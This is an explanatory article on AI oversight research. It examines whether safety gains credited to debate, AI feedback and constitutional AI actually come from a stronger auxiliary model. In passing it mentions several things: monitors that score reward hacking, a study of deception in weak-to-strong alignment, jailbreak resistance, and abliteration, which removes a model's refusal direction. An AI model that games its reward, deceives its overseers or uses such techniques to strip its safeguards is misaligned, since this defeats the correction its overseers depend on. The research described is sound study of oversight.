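# When safety gains come from a stronger auxiliary model rather than the method

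## How a second model enters a safety result

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting it when it goes wrong. People do some of this work, and language models do a growing share of it by grading answers, writing training examples for other models, arguing opposing sides of a question before a judge, and monitoring other models for misbehaviour. Experiments on oversight techniques therefore often involve two or more models, and it can be hard to tell whether a good result comes from the technique or from the ability of the extra model.

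Suppose researchers test whether debate helps a small model answer hard science questions. The small model gets 50 out of 100 questions right on its own. It gets 70 right when two copies of a much larger model argue for opposing answers and the small model reads the arguments and picks a side. The second condition adds both debate and access to a larger model that could probably have answered most of the questions itself. The small model might have scored 70, or even 80, if it had seen only the larger model's answers, without any arguments.

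Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, tested that missing condition on coding tasks and visual puzzles, with pairs such as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the debater and the weaker GPT-5-nano as the judge. When they removed the speeches and showed the judge only the debaters' proposed solutions, its verdicts were at least as accurate as before in nearly every setting. They concluded that any gain over the judge answering alone came entirely from seeing the stronger model's answers.

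### The roles a model can hold

The method is the procedure whose effect the researchers want to show, such as debate, a written constitution or a monitoring scheme. The target model is the one they train, oversee or evaluate. An auxiliary model is another model they add so the method can run. A model can have several roles in a study, and a stronger model can improve the result differently in each.

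| Role | What the model does | What a stronger model can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Writes answers that the target model learns to imitate | Better answers to imitate |
| Critic | Compares answers or objects to them, for training or for a judge to read | More accurate preferences, and objections that find real errors |
| Judge | Gives the verdict within a method | More correct verdicts, even without help |
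| Debater | Argues for an answer before a judge | More relevant facts and better arguments |
| Monitor | Reads another model's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags misbehaviour | More misbehaviour caught at the same rate of false alarms |
| Evaluator | Scores the final result of the study (a person or an answer key can also do this) | Scores closer to the truth |

Papers use these words loosely. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses "judges" for models that read a prompt and a response and give a score from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. In the terms above, these judges are monitors. They share a prompt template but use different underlying language models (backbones), and the researchers calibrated each judge separately because the models use different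 parts of the scale.

One model can also fill several roles. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 as teacher, critic and evaluator in the same experiments. They deliberately matched the critic to the evaluator so that training and testing would reward the same preferences. As a result, the final score measures how well a model's responses match GPT-4's preferences, which may differ from people's.

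Debate needs more care because the model being overseen is also the auxiliary that helps the judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their judge. The debaters are usually one underlying system arguing against itself, as the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* explains. For example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and the study reports the judge's score. A common comparison condition is consultancy, which keeps the strong model but removes the debate by having a single model argue for one answer without an opponent.

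### Training and oversight terms

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model to imitate example answers, which people or a teacher model can write. For prompts x paired with example answers y, training minimises the average of −log p(y | x), which raises the probability that the model gives to those answers.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. The target model usually produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person or a critic model marks the better one. In the standard version, a separate reward model r learns to score answers so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the target model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement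 learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the target model on the labelled pairs themselves.

Developers often train a model to imitate a strong model's answers and then train it on preferences, and the two stages may use different strong models. Sharma and colleagues point to ShareGPT, a popular training set in which GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. If GPT-4 then labels the preferences, the second stage introduces a better model as well as a different training procedure, so either or both could explain an improvement.

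*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an LLM judge as a language model that takes one or more samples, with some context, and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. Developers use these outputs to compare models, supply rewards in reinforcement learning and select synthetic training data, according to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). An LLM judge can therefore be part of the method or be used to evaluate whether the method worked.

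*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. The paper builds on sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check how well they did only at the end. In the paper's trial, participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant model, and an answer key stood in for the experts.

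### Two changes in one comparison

Write y(method, auxiliary) for the outcome that a study measures, such as the percentage of correct verdicts. The method is on or off. The auxiliary is strong or weak, and "weak" here includes the case where the weak model has nothing to draw on but itself. The debate experiment with the small model compared y(on, strong) with y(off, weak). Bringing in y(off, strong), the outcome when the strong model is available without the method, splits that difference into two parts:

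y(on, strong) − y(off, weak) = [y(on, strong) − y(off, strong)] + [y(off, strong) − y(off, weak)]

The term in the first brackets is what the method adds when the strong model is already present. The rest is what the strong model adds without the method. Researchers who ran only the two original conditions know the total gain but not how much came from each. A gain of 20 points could come entirely from the method or entirely from the model. It could also combine a gain of 30 from the model with a loss of 10 from the method, which would make a harmful method look successful. Something similar happened in Elasky and Nakasako's coding tests, where judges who saw only the proposed solutions did significantly better than judges who also read a debate.

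There is a further difficulty, which is that the same total can be split another way, through y(on, weak), the outcome when the method runs with a weak auxiliary:

y(on, strong) − y(off, weak) = [y(on, strong) − y(on, weak)] + [y(on, weak) − y(off, weak)]

Here the method's share is the part in the second brackets. It matches the method's share in the earlier split only if the method helps by the same amount with either auxiliary, and often there is little reason to expect that. Asking a critic for objections does nothing if the critic cannot find any errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. When the effect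 of debate varies with the auxiliary in this way, any claim about its size has to specify the auxiliary.

A strong model can also contribute to a safety result by designing the method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce faults such as deception in much smaller models. An agent could easily have improved a small model by writing its training data, but this would have shown little about the training method. So a monitor read each method's code and rejected the method if its data came from the agent, another frontier model or any larger model. Chen and colleagues write that under this rule "gains must come from the method itself".

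### Gap recovered

Studies of oversight often report how much of a distance a method closes:

gap recovered = (judge with help − judge alone) / (reference − judge alone)

A value of 0 means the help made no difference, and 1 means the judge reached the reference. The measure comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who applied it to training in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a strong model on labels from a weak one, then measured how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels.

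The two natural references for a judge with an auxiliary are the auxiliary answering the questions alone and a fully informed judge, meaning an expert or a judge who can see all the evidence. The choice can change the result a great deal, as the figures from Bowman and colleagues show. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, their participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model. On QuALITY, a reading test run with a five-minute limit, they scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model. These accuracies and the ones in the table give the following values for gap recovered.

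| Reference | MMLU accuracy | Gap recovered | QuALITY accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | undefined | 59.2% | 2.66 |
| Model alone, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 2.17 | 66.9% | 1.54 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 0.55 | 93.5% | 0.63 |

When the reference is the auxiliary alone, a value below 1 means the judge would have done better by copying the auxiliary's answers. A value above 1 means the two together outperformed the auxiliary alone, at least with that prompt. The expert reference shows how much room for improvement is left, but not whether copying would have been enough. For example, a reader can't tell from the 0.63 for QuALITY whether the model alone scored higher or lower than the people it was helping.

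The auxiliary-alone reference also has a weakness, because it assumes that the auxiliary answers honestly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debates about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Model judges scored 48% unaided and 92.5% with the full text. With debate they scored about 76%, recovering roughly 0.62 of the gap. A debater answering directly would probably have scored higher than the judge, because it had the text. But a judge overseeing a model cannot take its answers on trust, which is why the debate is needed.

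The formula also fails when the gap is small or negative. On MMLU, the plainly prompted model scored the same as the unaided participants, so the formula divides by zero. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the "weak" Mistral-7B scored 89.4% on a commonsense test, while the "strong" Llama3-8B scored only 89.1% after training on correct labels, so there was no gap to recover.

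### When no stronger model exists

Developers of a small model can nearly always find a stronger teacher or critic for it, but developers of the most capable model can use only copies of that model, weaker models and people. Burns and colleagues expect people to end up supervising models much smarter than themselves. An experiment whose auxiliary is stronger than its target tests a situation that developers of the most capable model will never be in. If the gain came from the auxiliary's capability, there is no reason to expect it to carry over to them. This may not matter to a company that only wants a safer small model.

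Some studies therefore use an auxiliary model that is weaker than the model being trained. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models, or nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewarded confidence in its own predictions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues kept a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student fixed while Claude agents searched for better ways to train the student on the teacher's labels. The gap recovered on a chat-preference test rose from 0.23, the best result two of the researchers had reached by hand, to 0.97. Because the teacher never changed, the rise can't have come from a better one. The result may be narrow, though, because when the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet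 4 with production training tools, the improvement was within the noise.

A weak model can also contribute without supplying labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the strong model writes several answers to a question and a weak critic comments on each. A frozen copy of the strong model receives the comments and acts as teacher to the strong model, which does not receive them. The weak critic doesn't have to solve the problem, because its comments only need to help the strong model use knowledge it already has.

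Unlike methods that borrow a stronger teacher, debate gets its help from the model under oversight, so that help will be available however capable the model becomes. It is still an open question whether the judge can keep up. Many experiments, including the one by Khan and colleagues, test this by hiding a text from a judge who is otherwise about as capable as the debaters. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes this as the easier design to get working with the models of the time, but says that a judge less capable than the debater is closer to the situation overseers will eventually face.

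## AI feedback from a critic stronger than the teacher

In 2023, developers of small open models often trained them first on GPT-3.5's answers, from datasets such as ShareGPT and UltraChat, and then on GPT-4's preferences. The second stage usually raised the models' scores, and developers credited AI feedback (RLAIF), but training on GPT-4's answers might have helped just as much.

Sharma and colleagues tested this in February 2024 by training models to imitate GPT-4. Every model they used is now obsolete, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. Their study is still the clearest case where copying the stronger model could produce a training gain that had been credited to a method.

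### How the experiment worked

The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, each with GPT-3.5's answer. They collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, so they could change the teacher without changing the prompts. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

In the imitation-only conditions, a base model learned from one teacher's answers to all the prompts. The RLAIF conditions had three steps:

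1. The base model learned to imitate the teacher on 10% of the prompts.
2. For each remaining prompt, the researchers paired an answer from the teacher with an answer from the newly trained model, and a critic (GPT-4 or Claude) marked the better one.
3. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Imitation used only 10% of the prompts, but Llama 7B scored nearly as well after imitating answers to 10% of them as after imitating answers to all of them. Most pipelines compare two answers from the model itself. In step 2, Sharma and colleagues took one of the two answers from the teacher because this produced better models, and they wanted to give RLAIF its best chance.

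The DPO loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)) ) ]

where x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the critic preferred and y_l is the other answer. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from the end of the imitation stage. Each log ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become since then, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio pulls ahead. At the start both ratios are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The researchers set β to 0.05. At that setting, a lead of 20 makes the term inside σ equal to 1 and brings the loss down to about 0.31. A smaller β lets the model move further from π₀ before the loss flattens out.

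The models were scored on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. A model's win rate is the percentage of its answers that an evaluator model prefers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 was both the critic and the evaluator, with the same prompt template in both roles. This should favour RLAIF, although GPT-4 may also favour imitators that write like it.

### Imitating the critic

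| Answers to imitate | Feedback stage | Result on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4 labels on the other 90% | Often more than 10 points above the baseline |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | Equal to or better than GPT-3.5 imitation with GPT-4 feedback |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4 labels on the other 90% | Little or no gain over imitating GPT-4 on all prompts |

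Feedback improved every base model that had first imitated GPT-3.5, though Llama 7B gained much less than the others from GPT-4's feedback. But imitating GPT-4 matched or beat this two-stage pipeline for every base model. The pattern was the same with Claude. When Claude was both teacher and critic for Llama 7B, feedback brought no improvement, and imitating Claude on all the prompts scored higher than the two-stage pipeline.

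Earlier work had not compared the two conditions with GPT-4 available in both. In these results, y(on, strong) − y(off, strong) was around zero and sometimes negative, so the feedback stage was no better than imitation as a way of using GPT-4.

It's harder to say how much of the original gain came from the gap between teacher and critic. The paper's abstract attributes the gain "virtually entirely" to the weaker teacher, while its discussion says "partially". "Partially" seems safer, because two models can reach the same score in different ways, and GPT-4's labels may have taught the models something that its answers also taught them. The researchers also never tried a weak critic. If GPT-3.5's labels had improved a model that already imitated GPT-3.5, the feedback procedure would have had some value without a stronger model. Under their hypothesis this gain would be small, but they did not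 test it.

People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a very good one, so human preferences can contain information that human-written answers lack. A language model, however, may need more computation to label a pair than to write one answer, because labelling means reading two full answers. Sharma and colleagues therefore limit their claim to pipelines that copy the human feedback procedure but replace the person with a model.

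### Why feedback added so little

One possible explanation is that some base models generate poor answers, so the critic has nothing useful to label. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 7B on pairs that included Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Both models had first been trained to imitate GPT-3.5.

| Model in training | Win rate with Llama 7B's preference data | Win rate with Mistral 7B's preference data |
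|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Switching to Mistral's data added 2.6 points for either model, which is not much more than the noise on 805 instructions. Switching the base model made a 23.5-point difference with either dataset, although some of that gap probably existed before the feedback stage. Llama 7B still responded weakly to feedback with the better data, so the weakness seems to come from the base model itself. The paper therefore names a strong base model as a second condition for RLAIF to help, along with a critic better than the teacher.

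The researchers also built a toy problem, called a bandit, in which a model simply chooses one of 100 actions. Each action has a true reward. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The other learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, which the researchers labelled with the true reward, so this critic never makes a mistake. They fitted a reward function r to the labels and computed the resulting policy:

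π(a) ∝ π_student(a) · exp(r(a) / β), with β = 0.1

The exponential raises the probability of good actions by multiplying the student's original probabilities. If the student almost never chooses actions near the 80th percentile, the preference data will contain almost none of them, and their probability will stay small even when the multiplier is large. Feedback improved the student, but imitating the teacher earned a higher average reward. A lower β would push the policy further towards high-reward actions, but would also make it exploit errors in the fitted reward.

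The bandit fits the first pipeline fairly well, because the pairs contained answers from GPT-3.5 and the student but none from GPT-4. It does not explain why feedback failed when GPT-4 was the teacher, since every pair then included a GPT-4 answer.

A later analysis of DPO offers a better explanation. At the first training step π equals π₀, so the gradient of the loss is

−(β/2) · E[ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

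If the rejected answers are random samples from the model, the second term averages to zero because the model's probabilities always sum to 1, and only the gradient for imitating y_w remains. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, proved that this stays approximately true throughout training when β is small and the rejected answers keep coming from the current model, except for one extra term that holds the model close to its starting point.

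They checked the result on an 8-billion-parameter model with a 12.7% win rate on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. Continued imitation of the best answers raised the win rate to 18.7% with one dataset and 35.8% with another. DPO with the same answers as the preferred ones raised it to 19.0% and 37.6%, respectively.

GPT-4 probably preferred its own answer in most of the pairs that Sharma and colleagues built with GPT-4 as teacher. If so, their feedback stage was close to a second round of imitation, and it unsurprisingly added little. It was not identical to imitation, because the rejected answers came from the model before DPO and stayed fixed during training. Still, the result is weaker evidence about feedback on pairs of a model's own answers, even though they report that such pairs gave worse models in their set-up.

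### A labeller the size of the target model

Google researchers had already tried feedback without a stronger labeller. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained PaLM 2 XS, the smallest PaLM 2 model they used, to summarise Reddit posts. Their baseline imitated summaries written by Reddit users. Human raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time when the much larger PaLM 2 L labelled the preferences, and 68% of the time when PaLM 2 XS did. The three-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

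The small labeller, PaLM 2 XS, agreed with people on 62.7% of the summarisation pairs, against 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. This 15-point drop in label accuracy came with a drop of only 3 points in win rate, which suggests that most of the gain did not depend on the larger model.

Imitation could still explain the summarisation result. The same-size labeller was a version of PaLM 2 XS that Google had trained to follow instructions, while the baseline had learned from summaries written by Reddit users. Those users were a fairly weak teacher, since raters preferred summaries from RLAIF with the large labeller to theirs 79% of the time. The same-size labeller might have written better summaries than the baseline without any feedback procedure, but Lee and colleagues did not train a model on the labeller's summaries to find out.

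Their experiment on helpful dialogue avoids this problem because the labeller and the starting model were identical copies of the same model. The labeller scored each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time, and neither imitation of a better teacher nor feedback from a better critic can account for this gain.

This contradicts Sharma and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. They expected AI feedback to work when the training data contains good enough answers and the labels are accurate. In the dialogue experiment, the labeller also scored new answers that the model produced as it improved, whereas Sharma and colleagues used a fixed set of pairs. The final scores also came from people in one study and from the critic in the other.

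### Retests in 2025 and 2026

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model whose training had already included answers from people and from GPT-4o. In the standard next stage, models of up to about 72 billion parameters write answers and GPT-4o picks the better ones. Geng and colleagues replaced both the answer-writing models and GPT-4o with two small Qwen 2.5 models, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better.

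| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Strong models' answers, GPT-4o labels | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B preferred over Qwen 1.5B, labelled by size | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen pairs, GPT-4o labels | 62.9 |

Qwen 3B averaged 57.5 on its own, about the same as the starting model, so the 6.2-point gain didn't come from copying better answers. Using a stronger critic didn't increase the gain. The paper's title refers to the hypothesis that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what it could write itself.

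Imitation did worse than preference training. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate answers from weaker models, its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it to prefer those answers over even worse ones raised the average to 64.5. Tülu improved more from preference training with Qwen 3B's answers as the preferred ones than from imitating Qwen 72B's answers. This is nearly the reverse of the 2024 result, although Tülu had already imitated strong models and may have had little to gain from doing more of it.

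*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, describes the same kind of saturation. Further imitation of reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but training it to prefer that reasoning over worse responses improved it. In both cases preference training helped even though a strong teacher had come first, so the finding that feedback adds little in that situation does not hold for every pipeline.

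The paired-answer approach has not worked everywhere. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo2-1B on a dataset with answers from many models and labels from an LLM judge, and its average over four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When they instead used pairs of answers from two models, labelled by model size, the average fell by 0.14 points across the pairs they tried.

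Their explanation is that a model can learn to recognise which generator wrote an answer instead of learning what makes the answer better. Suppose the preferred generator uses some feature of style in a share p_c of its answers, and the other generator uses it in a share p_r. Someone who looked only at that feature could guess the preferred answer with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone are enough to tell which model wrote an answer with 75% accuracy, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this. For one pair of models, a simple classifier given only formatting could separate their answers to maths problems almost perfectly.

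The judged dataset also came from a wider range of generators, so Curci and colleagues tried nine generators with no judge. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one model and from 0.82 to 2.00 for another, but one of the four models they trained did not improve. All four stayed well below their results with the judged data. The remaining difference could come from the judge's labels or from the particular models that wrote the original answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

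A stronger critic can also be less useful than a weaker one when it writes comments instead of labels. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes cases in which Qwen3-32B wrote higher-rated critiques than Qwen3-8B, but a fixed Qwen3-8B model followed less of the advice when it revised its answer. In one case, the larger critic suggested reworking a story's symbolism, motivations, climax and ending together, while the smaller one suggested local changes. The researchers selected these cases to show the mismatch, so the examples don't show how common it is.

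### Whether the result carries over to safety

Sharma and colleagues measured how well models followed instructions. A higher win rate on AlpacaEval does not show that a model is more honest or more likely to refuse a dangerous request, so we can't tell from their study whether safety gains from AI feedback also come from a stronger critic.

In Lee and colleagues' one safety measurement, human raters judged 88% of responses harmless after RLAIF, 76% after training on human preferences and 64% for the baseline. But the labeller was PaLM 2 L, which is much larger than the model being trained. They did not repeat the test with a same-size labeller or train the small model to imitate PaLM 2 L's answers. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of using a larger model, and the 2023 pipelines had the same problem.

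*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) compares imitation and feedback in a study of deception. A weak model learns from human preference data and then supervises a strong one, and the researchers vary whether each model learns by imitation or by reinforcement learning. Because the supervisor is always the weaker model, a stronger critic could not explain any benefit from feedback.

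Stronger models are not always safer to learn from. The average score of Geng and colleagues' Tülu models on six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 87.3 after training on the strongly supervised data, and to 85.5 after training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs instead. They suspect that the prompts shared by both datasets caused much of the decline. Qwen 3B also scored only 57.6 on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, while the smaller Qwen 1.5B scored 71.1. Training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's answers therefore probably made it easier to jailbreak.

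## Constitutional AI: the principles and the model that applies them

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback began with constitutional AI, a method that used no stronger model. Developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses them to correct its own answers and to label preferences. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used the method to make a helpful assistant less harmful without any human labels for harm. All their models came from one series, and the largest had 52 billion parameters.

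Sharma and colleagues' explanation for later pipelines, that the critic was stronger than the teacher, therefore doesn't apply here. But the models that applied the constitution had already learned a lot about harm from their training text, and they might have done just as well if simply asked to be less harmful.

### The two stages

The method starts from a helpful-only model. Anthropic had trained this model with RLHF on human judgements of helpfulness but not of harm, so it complied with many harmful requests. The first stage goes as follows:

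1. The helpful-only model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response.
2. The researchers draw one of 16 principles at random, and the model critiques its answer as that principle directs. One principle asks how the answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal".
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of its critique.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with freshly drawn principles until there are four revisions.
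5. A pretrained model learns to imitate all the revisions, together with the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests.

In one example, the helpful-only model recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Its critique described the hacking as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and its revision advised against it.

The second stage replaces human harm labels. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model (a critic, in the terms used so far) then reads both answers and one of another 16 principles, laid out as a multiple-choice question. If it gives the two options probabilities p_A and p_B, the label is

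t = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A feedback model that puts 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B therefore produces a label of 0.75 for A. Bai and colleagues train a reward model, which they call a preference model, on these labels, then use it to train the first-stage model with reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the limit, the target model learned to give more extreme responses.

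| Role | Who or what filled it |
|---|---|
| Writing answers, critiques and revisions | Helpful-only model |
| Learning from the revisions | Pretrained model |
| Writing the pairs for labelling | Model from the first stage |
| Labelling harm | Pretrained model, or the helpful-only model when it reasoned step by step |
| Labelling helpfulness | People |
| Scoring answers during reinforcement learning | Preference model trained on both kinds of label |
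| Evaluating the final models | Crowdworkers |

The constitution replaced only the human labels for harm. The helpful-only model learned from human judgements of helpfulness, and the first-stage model then imitated its answers to about 135,000 ordinary requests. The preference model learned directly from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, along with 182,831 AI comparisons of harm.

### What did the work in 2022

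Crowdworkers found the final model more harmless than one that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. However, the two models' harm labels differed in the standard applied as well as in who applied it. The human harm labels came from earlier work in which crowdworkers chose the less harmful answer, which often meant rewarding evasive ones such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer answers in which the model explained its objections. A model trained on human labels collected under the new instructions might have come closer to the final model's result.

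Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles. Using more had no significant effect on the harmlessness of the revisions, as scored by a preference model trained on human harm labels. They expected more principles to produce more varied answers, which would help reinforcement learning, but did not measure this. In the labelling stage, they judged by inspection that 16 principles gave a more robust preference model than one. They did no runs without principles, which would be hard to arrange in the first stage because the principle is itself the request to critique and revise.

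When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, results got worse for smaller models but didn't noticeably change for large ones. Many of the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful. A large model could apparently work out what to remove from the revision request alone. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

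The strength of the feedback model clearly affected the accuracy of its labels. The researchers tested this on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Of these, 221 came from earlier work and had become easy for models, so the researchers wrote 217 new ones to be harder. Larger models picked the better answer more often, and reasoning step by step helped the larger ones further. Based on this trend, the researchers expected models above 52 billion parameters to compete with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The test did not measure the behaviour of models trained on the labels.

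These results fit the idea that performance depends mostly on a model's existing grasp of harm, and that the principle mainly prompts the model to use it. The wording of the principles may matter too. Models trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although Bai and colleagues judged this only by reading samples.

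Lee and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving the same labeller either brief or detailed instructions. The detailed instructions improved its agreement with people on summaries but had mixed effects on helpful and harmless dialogue. Adding two worked examples to the brief instructions raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%. Longer instructions were therefore not clearly better for a labeller whose judgements of harm already partly matched people's.

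### Replications with small models

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B. Attacks on the trained model succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 71% for the baseline. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell by nearly 10%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Some of its outputs also collapsed into repeating the same polite closing sentence.

Zhang used stronger models at two points in training Llama. Llama was first fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers so that it would follow instructions, and it then wrote its own critiques and revisions. GPT-4o labelled about 6,000 preference pairs for a final round of DPO. The GPT-4 answers can't explain the improvement, because the baseline was trained on them too. GPT-4o's labels might, but Zhang reports neither the scores before DPO nor a run in which Llama did the labelling. The paper also doesn't identify the evaluator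 that decided whether an attack had succeeded.

Zhang traced the collapse to Llama's revisions, which contained repeated emojis that the model had learned to copy, and proposed that a more advanced model check the revisions before training. Zhang also suggested that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. A single run with one 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for that, especially since a simple filter for repeated emojis might have prevented the collapse.

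Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision without training or an outside critic. They suppressed refusals in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing a single direction from the models' activations, a technique called abliteration. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, critiqued its own answers and rewrote them.

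The two Llama-based models gave far fewer harmful answers after revision. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved much less, usually because their critiques missed the harm. Some critiques suggested improvements to the harmful answer. Llama 3.1's critiques often identified a problem, but its revisions only added a warning.

All four models received almost the same instructions, so the model applying them made a large difference. General ability does not explain which models succeeded. A Llama model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had the best results, yet it scored only 55.7% on MMLU after abliteration, while the others scored 68% to 71%. Its training in step-by-step reasoning may have helped.

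Abliteration itself could explain some of the variation. It cut Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, but barely changed the scores of the Llama models. Qwen still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety, which suggests it could recognise harm in some formats but not in an open-ended critique. Like Zhang's study, the paper does not name the evaluator that scored the answers.

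The effect of revision can also vary widely among models that already have the constitution in their prompt. *Reflect* (2026) compares each model's first answer under a constitution with its answer after self-revision. On one set of prompts, violations of the principles fell from 47.3% to 13.3% for a Claude model, but only from 4.0% to 2.9% for a Mistral model, which had little room to improve. Because the model and the principles stay the same, these gains come from the revision process, including the extra computation it uses.

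### One constitution, several annotators

Giving the same constitution to several models partly tests how much depends on the model that applies it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives principles from preferences. A model reads pairs of answers with the preferred one marked and proposes rules that could explain each choice. The procedure then merges similar rules, tests how well each one reproduces the original choices, and keeps the best. An annotator model uses those rules to label preferences in new pairs.

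The main experiment used 65 human preferences to derive rules and another 65 to test them. Another version reversed every preference, so that the answer people liked less counted as correct. An annotator can't do well on this version by relying on its existing preferences.

| Annotator | Original preferences, no constitution | Original, with constitution | Reversed, no constitution | Reversed, with constitution |
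|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% | 35.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The constitution made little difference on the original preferences, and GPT-4o agreed with people slightly less often when it had one. On the reversed preferences, the constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement by almost 40 points but GPT-3.5-Turbo's by less than 4, even though GPT-4o had written the constitutions for both.

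However, much of the constitution's effect on GPT-4o may simply have been to make it pick the worse answer. Reversing every verdict GPT-4o gave without a constitution would have scored 72.3%, higher than its score with one.

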